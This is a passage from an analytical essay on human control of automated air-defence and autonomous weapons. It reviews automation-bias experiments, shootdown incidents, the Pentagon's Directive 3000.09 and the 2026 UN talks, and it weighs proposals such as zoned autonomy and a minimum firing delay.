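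Critics worry that success in these narrow settings will help justify automatic weapons elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* notes that older defensive systems often stayed in one place, close to their operators, and attacked only fixed types of target. The campaign group PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) adds that weapons such as Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Bode and Watts argue that decades of using air defences have still made a smaller human role seem normal, without governments openly debating it.

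There are signs that automatic guns are being extended from aerial targets to targets on the ground, including people. SIPRI describes robotic sentry guns that resemble a ship's close-in guns but usually target people, and Israel has used one type along the Gaza border. According to TechSpot, Bullfrog's maker has also published footage of the gun switching from aerial to ground targets.

A good record against rockets is little evidence of how safely a machine could choose people to shoot. A rocket's path helps to identify it, but the way someone walks across a field may not show whether they are a farmer or a soldier.

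Michael Carey, writing for the Lieber Institute, builds on Aegis practice to argue for wider autonomy on land. He would let commanders divide the battlefield into areas and set a limit on autonomy in each one for a fixed period. Where there were no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably certified weapon could attack a defined type of target without approval for each attack. In an area containing a hospital, only weapons with a higher certification could attack this way. The rule for empty areas would recreate some of the conditions that make rocket defence safer. But commanders would have to know that an area was empty, and they could be mistaken, as Gettysburg's crew were when they thought that all the friendly jets had landed.

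## Experiments on people who approve or veto a machine's choice

Accident records leave out most of the shots crews refused. In an experiment, researchers can decide when the machine will be wrong and count how many people notice. The most relevant studies compare human-in-the-loop control, which researchers call management by consent, with human-on-the-loop control, or management by exception. Few involve firing a weapon, and the one closest to an automatic mode had only 12 participants.

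### Consent against exception

Ruff and colleagues studied people supervising up to four simulated unmanned aircraft. In their first study, in 2002, people performed best and understood the situation best under management by consent. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a follow-up two years later found no difference.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested giving people a limited time to veto a computer's use of weapons. Nine of their 12 volunteers were officer trainees or serving US Air Force officers. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each volunteer ran two half-hour missions in which four simulated aircraft had to bomb a list of targets on schedule. The researchers assigned three volunteers to each of four levels of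 automation. At the lowest level, people read the schedule from a table and gave every order to arm and fire. At the highest, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed the step during a countdown of up to 30 seconds.

Occasionally a message arrived, with a warning sound, that removed a target from the list. Anyone who missed it could bomb a target that was no longer authorised, either by giving the order or by failing to stop the computer. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the quieter mission and three in the busier one. The group made it once in the quieter mission (roughly 4 per cent of the nominal chances) and seven times in the busier one (roughly 19 per cent).

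The study's summary says that more of these errors occurred under management by exception, and Cummings and Mitchell interpret them as automation bias. The results do not support this, because the differences between the four levels were well within what chance could produce (p = 0.878). People who gave every firing order themselves had no automatic trigger to become complacent about, yet they also made more of these errors than the two middle groups. Errors rose by a statistically significant amount from the quieter mission to the busier one, so being busy is a better-supported explanation than having a veto.

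The experiment shows that a veto can fail even when there is time to use it. People had up to 30 seconds, with one countdown before arming and another before firing, yet some attacks went ahead after they had cancelled them. The study had only three people at each level, too few to show whether approval would have been safer.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A veto is useful only if the supervisor notices a reason to use it. Mitchell and colleagues recorded how long aircraft sat idle, ran late or flew through danger while they needed an order. Failure to notice that anything was wrong accounted for 63 per cent of the lost time in the quieter mission and 72 per cent in the busier one, far more than giving orders or dealing with another aircraft first. One participant left an aircraft circling a target for nearly five minutes before noticing.

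The veto group scored higher than the others on understanding the current situation, but the score depended partly on how long aircraft waited at targets because people had lost track of them. Automatic firing removes much of that waiting whether or not the person is paying attention, so the higher score may be partly due to the computer.

These volunteers were busy, whereas an air-defence crew may wait for hours with nothing to do. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal. He had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Mackworth's task was much duller than watching an air picture, and his observers only had to detect a signal, not judge whether a computer had mislabelled it.

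Rare errors cause a second difficulty, even for an alert supervisor. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 engagements and gets ten wrong. A very good supervisor stops eight of those ten and mistakenly stops only 1 per cent of the correct ones. That is still about 100 mistaken vetoes, so more than nine vetoes in ten would block a correct shot. Supervisors who learn this from experience have a sensible reason to hesitate before vetoing, and their hesitation will sometimes let the machine shoot down a friendly aircraft.

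### Displays and training after Vincennes

The losses on Stark and Flight 655 led the US Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Over several years, its researchers ran experiments on how to design displays and train people for decisions like those made in the two incidents. The programme addressed the kind of failure that occurred on Vincennes, where the crew had the airliner's altitude on a console but did not look at it. Because TADMUS aimed to help people make decisions themselves, it bears more directly on human-in-the-loop control than on a supervisor's veto.

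A display that looks helpful can also make performance worse. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, one group saw a timeline that highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, with a suggestion for spreading out the work. In the busier mission, this group performed worst of the four, below the group that had only a plain table. People with the timeline kept asking headquarters to postpone attacks to tidy up the later schedule, and neglected the aircraft that needed them immediately.

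### Choosing a missile with a computer's advice

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied management by consent. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that could change targets in flight, and wanted to know how much a computer should help when a new target appeared. After about an hour and a half of training, sixty-four engineering students each solved two problems on paper, choosing which missile to redirect. For one problem they had only a table of facts about the missiles, while for the other the table also had symbols ranking the three possible choices. The students had all passed a quiz on these symbols before starting.

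Half of the students heard intelligence that was not included in the ranking and that made its first choice wrong. The students decided faster with the ranking but were no more accurate overall. Students given a wrong recommendation gave more wrong answers than those given a correct one (p = 0.024).

This suggests automation bias, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Students given the wrong recommendation also had a harder problem, because they had to combine the table with the extra intelligence. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for paired observations, although different students saw the right and wrong advice. Still, they left the ranking out of their next prototype as a precaution. The computer would find every missile that could reach the target, and a person would choose among them without a recommendation.

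Professionals can be misled in the same way. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than those without it when the advice was right, but worse when it was wrong. The value of such an aid depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm the errors do. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that a computer that is not perfectly reliable should display information rather than tell the pilot what to do.

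### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

In the largest experiment on this question, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants were most likely to change their answers when the advice came from an AI system described as well tested. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more judged it more accurately.

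In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft with a limit of seven or ten seconds.

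In most rounds, the participant then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. The description said either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the civilians switched to its answer about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The civilians in the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing.

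These results are encouraging for the army, but they do not show that military training caused the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. It may be sensible for someone who is guessing to follow a well-tested adviser, so some of the civilians' switching may not have been bias. However, practice scores did not predict switching within the sample, although the five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

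The 8 and 18 per cent figures may also understate the influence of bad advice. They appear to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the AI's wrong answer, so the participant could not be misled into switching. If 60 people in 100 began with the right answer and 18 of them switched, the bad advice would have misled 30 per cent of the people who started out right.

Both groups committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably helped them. Patriot's operators in 2003 saw the computer's missile label first and then had to find a reason to doubt it. Asking operators to judge a track before showing them the computer's label might make their check more independent, but it would take seconds they may not have.

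### Refusing good advice

People can also trust a reliable system too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In air defence, this could lead an operator to stop a shot at a real missile. Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 45.1 per cent for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets.

Those figures are almost certainly too high. The civilian analysis covered 1,592 rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about half of them, or roughly 800. The researchers counted 718 cases of aversion, which would mean that people rejected about nine out of ten correct recommendations. It is much more likely that the count includes people who agreed with the AI from the start and kept their correct answer, which is not aversion. The experiment may still have found real cases of people clinging to a wrong answer,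 but the published figures do not separate them from the people who were already right.

Kahn and colleagues also cite USS Vincennes as a case of aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The ship's tapes do not support this. Aegis recorded the civilian transponder code and the climb but did not label the aircraft an airliner, so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

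Montgomery found distrust among Aegis operators, and Patriot officers ignored 15 missile tracks in 2003. These are better examples of people doubting a machine, but even they do not prove aversion. Distrust is a mistake only if the machine is more reliable than the person believes, and both groups had reasons for doubt.

### A test for rubber-stamping

Critics often call a hurried human check a rubber stamp. Researchers can measure this by comparing how often people let the machine go ahead when it is right and when it is wrong. If the two rates are nearly the same, the check adds almost nothing. Researchers count the shots people approve under control by consent, and the shots they do not stop under control by exception.

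Suppose two crews each face 200 simulated engagements, 180 of them correct and 20 wrong:

| | Correct shots allowed | Wrong shots allowed | All shots allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 171 of 180 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Crew B | 178 of 180 (99%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |

Both crews approve 95 per cent of the shots. Crew A refuses ten shots but is still a rubber stamp, because its refusals have nothing to do with whether the machine is right. Crew B stops eight of the 20 wrong shots and two correct ones. An army that published only the overall approval rate would make the two crews look equally careful.

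The test needs enough wrong engagements to be informative. A crew that catches half of all errors would still miss all five in about one of every 32 tests with five errors each. Errors in service may be too rare, so testers would have to insert them without warning. The crew must also be able, in principle, to detect the errors. If a false track shows a false speed and no other sensor covers the area, a failure to stop the shot is better evidence about the equipment than about the crew.

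Testers could then repeat the exercise with windows of five, ten and 30 seconds to find out how much time people need before their decisions start to depend on whether the machine is right. The experiments described here did not do this. Mitchell and colleagues used a single time limit of 30 seconds. Kahn and colleagues used two time limits, but they also varied how much of the aircraft was hidden, and their main comparison was between cadets and civilians.

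### Twenty seconds for a Lavender target

The best-known claim of rubber-stamping in a real war concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to help identify suspected members of armed groups. Unnamed intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972, in a report published in April 2024, that they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army denied that Lavender produced a list of people to attack. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

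Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders would accept. The two explanations are compatible, since a commander who accepts a low standard of proof may also accept a short check. The officers' account is specific, but outsiders cannot verify it, and the army has an interest in denying it.

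Even if the figure of 20 seconds is right, the officers may not have been rubber-stamping, because a short check can catch an obvious mistake. Judging this would require knowing how many correct and incorrect Lavender targets they approved, and the army has not published those figures. The check's value also depends on what the officers looked for. Confirming that the target is a man would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man.

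As +972 described it, this was management by consent, because a strike needed an officer's approval, so it is not evidence about how well people use a veto. The time pressure also differed, because a missile's speed limits how long a ship's crew can think, whereas an army choosing people to bomb can usually take longer. If the checks really lasted 20 seconds, that was largely a result of how many targets the army chose to process.

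### From volunteers to trained crews

No lives depended on the answers in these experiments. The volunteers had at most a couple of hours of training, mostly worked alone, and had no senior officer waiting for an answer. Real crews should know their equipment much better, but they also have to cope with fear, fatigue and rank, and can mislead one another, as the crew of Vincennes did.

The advice in the aircraft-identification experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas a weapon in service should be wrong far less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An experiment with frequent errors may therefore make people look more alert than they would be after months with a reliable system.

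Training does not remove automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that interface design contributes to it even among highly trained users such as pilots. What the training teaches also matters. West Point tries to teach cadets to match their trust to a system's proven accuracy, but Hawley found that Patriot crews before 2003 learned to trust theirs without question. The cadets' 8 per cent is therefore a poor forecast for a Patriot crew. Testing trained crews on their own equipment, with unexpected false tracks, would give a better one.

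## What counts as control: the rules and the dispute over them

Tests could measure how many of a machine's mistakes trained crews catch, but they could not establish how many a crew must catch for its role to count as control. American policy leaves that judgement largely to the people who build and command each weapon. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not settled the question, and in November 2026 governments gave themselves another two years.

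### What American policy requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the rewrite dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the change made little difference. Under this definition, Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special are autonomous weapons.

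The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not say what level is appropriate. It does not require a person to approve each shot, and as Horowitz pointed out in War on the Rocks, it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. In 2021, a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that the policy required a person to authorise engagements. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called this simply wrong.

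A flexible standard is useful because no single amount of judgement would suit both a gun with five seconds to fire and a missile that searches for an hour. But it is hard to show that any weapon fails to meet such a standard. The directive's design rules, which Wood (2026) quotes, are easier to check. The weapon must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them clear feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

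Two of the failures described earlier would be hard to reconcile with those rules. The new watch on Gettysburg did not know the ship was losing IFF replies. In 2003, nine years before the directive existed, an order to prepare a Patriot battery's launchers could also make them fire.

### The exemption for air defence

Senior Pentagon officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, but supervised air defences are largely exempt. The rule's earlier wording allowed these systems to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they did not select humans as targets.

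The 2023 version extended the exemption to networked defence of crewed platforms and to supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and robotic vehicles, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

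The case for automatic fire is weaker when the vehicle being defended has nobody aboard, because losing a robot is much less bad than shooting down a friendly crew. Protecting a ship with 300 sailors aboard can justify firing on much weaker evidence.

The exemption now applies to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. This excludes a robotic sentry gun that aims at people, but it does little to protect aircrew, because a Tornado or Super Hornet counts as equipment even with two people aboard.

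The exemption covers only the senior review, so these weapons must still meet the design rules. It exists because incoming attacks are urgent, not because supervised air defences rarely make mistakes. Patriot's record suggests that a review by senior officials would be useful, at least when engineers change how the software labels tracks, and officials could complete it long before anyone has to fire.

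### An overdue update

The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which put the deadline at 3 September.

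In late September the government had still not published a new version of the 2023 text, Tan (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, citing The Washington Post. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but a weapon that does so can still fire at the wrong aircraft.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and an internal Pentagon memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

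### The UN talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) drafted possible elements of an accord. The group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That description appears to include air defences in automatic mode.

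The summer 2026 draft required human judgement and control, with four practical measures. It also required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to a working paper by the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war. On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats had much of this removed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the cuts included a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Tan added that the words "predictable" and "reliable" were also cut, and that the two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, so smaller delegations could not keep up. Both accounts relay the same Washington Post investigation, so they do not confirm each other.

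A reasonable objection to the rule on reviewing targets was that it would have ruled out Phalanx in automatic mode if it had meant a fresh check of every target. A workable rule would need to exempt such defences or let a captain review a class of targets in advance. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the meeting that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. But speed is no reason to remove "predictable" and "reliable", because a supervisor with five seconds to act depends on those qualities more than one with five minutes.

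The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that even the weakened text was enough of a basis for negotiating a treaty.

The treaty's review conference in November was the next chance to begin negotiations. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count halfway through the week. The fullest account of the final night is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions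 had been removed.

The countries agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that others might view it more pessimistically. The agreement changes nothing for air-defence crews for now. The general laws of war still apply, but no international rule sets how long a veto must last or what a supervisor must know.

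### Must someone be able to question each shot?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign group Article 36, which in 2013 called for such control over individual attacks. To learn what such control means in practice, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had been involved in shootdowns.

They conclude that human control has become meaningless in some situations, in two senses. Crews cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex and demand too much of them. People have also been left with fewer decisions as machines have gradually taken over more tasks.

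The claim about deliberation is clearly right for Phalanx and Trophy. It is less true of the shootdowns that Bode and Watts examine, because the captain of Vincennes and the Tor operator near Tehran could both have held fire and, by most accounts, had time to check something first. Those cases show people deciding on bad information, and are weaker evidence that a machine had taken the decision away from them.

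The historical claim is harder to test, because a catalogue shows which tasks a system can perform, but not how often crews let it perform them or whether crews of older weapons made better decisions. Patriot's history does support the claim, since the army first told units to avoid automatic mode and later came to rely on it.

Bode and Watts want international law to include their three requirements (understanding the system, understanding the situation and being able to question the machine) and the power to abort. Understanding the system includes knowing its weaknesses, such as trouble classifying tracks. This part of the proposal has the best support in the record. Nobody had warned Patriot crews that the computer could mistake a jet for a missile, and nobody told Gettysburg's watch about the IFF. Passing on such warnings takes no time away from an engagement.

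The requirement to question the machine causes more difficulty, because no crew has time to question Trophy's choice. A law that applied the requirement strictly would ban Trophy. Bode and Watts would probably answer that exempting systems like Trophy is how a smaller human role came to seem normal.

That is a good argument for their other proposal, that governments should disclose how crews use these weapons. Outsiders still do not know which firing mode Gravely used, or whether any ship in the Red Sea used Auto-Special. Navies could publish how many shots they fired in each mode and still keep the exact thresholds secret.

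### Control set in advance

Wood argues that people can control even a weapon they cannot recall if they limit beforehand what it may attack and where, and tie its use to a definite human decision. The weapon then extends a person's will rather than replacing it, so he sees no need for control to be exercised at the moment of firing. He thinks some definitions of meaningful human control are disguised bans, because no weapon that works without live supervision could satisfy them.

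Wood's example is a thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature to suit. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood says the owner controlled the thermostat all along but forgot about the colleague. By the same reasoning, a captain who leaves automatic fire on while friendly jets return controls the ship's weapons but uses that control badly.

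This is persuasive about responsibility, but a weapon's task is harder than a thermostat's. A thermostat measures warmth, which is what its owner cares about, whereas a weapon can measure only signs of hostility, such as speed, height and a missing IFF reply. A captain can therefore choose sensible limits and still hit a friendly ship, as happened when Jarrett's gun fired at chaff near Missouri and hit the battleship.

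Limits also express a person's will only if that person knows what they include. An Aegis captain can find out, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on rules that others had written. Nobody had decided that a jet descending towards Kuwait should count as a missile, so it is hard to say whose will the battery was carrying out.

Wood agrees with Bode and Watts that someone who presses a button without understanding the weapon or the situation is not really in control, but disagrees with them about when that understanding has to be applied. The answer depends on how much can change between setting the weapon and its firing. Very little changes for a tank under attack in open country, but a great deal can change for a ship escorting a carrier, and a decision made that morning may be badly out of date.

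Wood also assumes that the people deploying these weapons act in good faith. That assumption is fair in a paper on what control could be, but a treaty has to work even when some governments act in bad faith.

### Who answers for the settings

Michael Carey, who proposed matching autonomy to areas on a map, focuses mainly on who bears responsibility. He argues in his Lieber Institute article that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He would instead base responsibility on the commander's choice of program and of where and when it may run.

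Under his scheme, every permission would carry the name of the person who gave it, the time it was given and an expiry time. After a mistake, investigators could ask whether the commander had judged the area correctly and whether the weapon should have been certified. Carey cites a similar idea from David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who would have commanders assign weights to legal considerations and log them.

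Such a log would have helped in 2003 to establish who had left the batteries in automatic and whether the tactical director knew. The expiry time could also prevent some accidents, because the weapon returns to its most restrictive setting when the permission expires. An escort's permission for automatic fire could be set to expire ten minutes before friendly jets were due. If missiles arrived in those ten minutes, though, the crew would have to approve each shot or renew the permission in a hurry.

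Identifying who is to blame does not save the aircraft, and it can put too much blame on one officer. If Eyer is right that NAVSEA gave Gettysburg software with known defects and did not warn the crew, a log of the captain's settings would have recorded his decisions but not NAVSEA's. The people who certify the software would also need to sign for it.

### A five-second minimum

ARI warns that an operator needs at least a few seconds to think, so a simple safeguard might be for the weapon to show which track it is about to attack and then wait a fixed time, such as five seconds, before firing.

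In five seconds, someone already watching the screen can read one or two numbers. That could be enough to see that an aircraft identified as attacking is climbing, or that a track identified as a ballistic missile is flying at the speed of a jet. Five seconds is too short to call headquarters, or to radio a pilot and wait for an answer. Studies of drivers suggest that someone who has been looking elsewhere may need three of those seconds to grasp what is happening. When four tracks appear together, the operator has little more than a second for each.

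The wait would have been most useful in the Karbala Gap. If Hawley is right, the tactical director wanted only to get the launchers ready and did not expect them to fire. A countdown on the screen would have revealed the misunderstanding in time to put the launchers back on standby.

The cost depends on the attack:

| Attack | Distance covered in five seconds | Effect of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone at 50 m/s | 250 m | Small, if the crew has minutes of warning |
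| Rocket with a 43-second flight | About 1.5 km | Uses about an eighth of the flight |
| Missile at 300 m/s, already within Phalanx's range | 1.5 km | Uses the gun's whole effective range |
| Missile at 900 m/s | 4.5 km | May cost the ship its second shot |
| Anti-tank missile fired from 400 m | Hits after 1.3 seconds | Makes the defence useless |

The earlier time-budget example, in which a radar detects a missile at 30 km and the last useful shot is at 6 km, shows how a ship can lose its second shot. Suppose the missile flies at 900 metres per second, the interceptor averages 800, the computer needs five seconds to establish the track, and the ship needs two seconds to see whether the interceptor has hit. With no wait, the first interceptor launches when the missile is 25.5 km away and meets it at 12 km. If it misses, the ship can fire again when the missile is at about 10 km.

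With a five-second wait before each shot, the first interceptor meets the missile at just under 10 km. The second cannot launch until the missile is 3.6 km away, which is too late. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, independently of the other, the wait raises the chance that the missile gets through from 9 to 30 per cent.

Most of that added risk is avoidable. If the wait applied only to the first shot at each track, the ship could fire again at about 8 km and the risk would return to 9 per cent. The countdown could also start before the target comes within range. If a Phalanx signalled its target five seconds before it could usefully fire, the wait would not delay its first shot.

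A minimum wait is a sensible default for Patriot and for ships' longer-range missiles, with exceptions for last-ditch guns and systems like Trophy. It would not be enough by itself, since the volunteers Mitchell and colleagues tested sometimes missed even a 30-second countdown. The countdown should appear next to the evidence most likely to expose a mistake, such as speed, altitude and whether the IFF is working.

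### Does a fast enemy force a fast defence?

The usual objection to any such wait is that a side that stops to think will lose to an enemy whose weapons act at machine speed. NATO air-power thinkers cited by Carey conclude that as events move faster, people should shift further from approving shots to holding a veto over them.

The argument is correct for incoming missiles, because the missile's arrival sets the deadline. Extra sailors would not have given Gravely's crew more than about six seconds at the end. The argument is much weaker for choosing targets in general, though people often extend it that far. An army that has found an ammunition depot or a suspected fighter can usually decide when to attack, and by waiting it risks losing an opportunity rather than a ship.

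Directive 3000.09 limits its exemption to urgent attacks and equipment, which is roughly the right scope. The ICRC (2026) would go further with a similar but binding rule, which would forbid autonomous weapons from targeting people directly and limit their targets to objects that are military by nature. An anti-ship missile is clearly such an object, but a van that might be carrying fighters is not.

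Some cases fall in between. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes. An enemy that can attack a hundred targets an hour also has an advantage over an army that can review only ten, even if no single attack is urgent. The army can partly make up for this by training more people to review targets, but only up to a limit. If it then lowers its standards to keep pace, it has to choose how many mistakes to accept.

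Carey's evidence from Ukraine is mostly about drones that lose contact with their operators after a person has chosen the target. In a belt 15 to 25 km deep on each side of the front, jamming often cuts the link to a drone, so the operator's part may end when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from its target. Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen, but a weaker reason to let the drone choose the target. Carey also acknowledges that drones on fibre-optic cables cannot be jammed.

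Fast reactions on both sides also make it harder to recover from a mistake. When the American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery in 2003, the battery did not fire back. If both weapons had been set to respond automatically, one misidentification could have started an exchange of fire before anyone realised they were on the same side.
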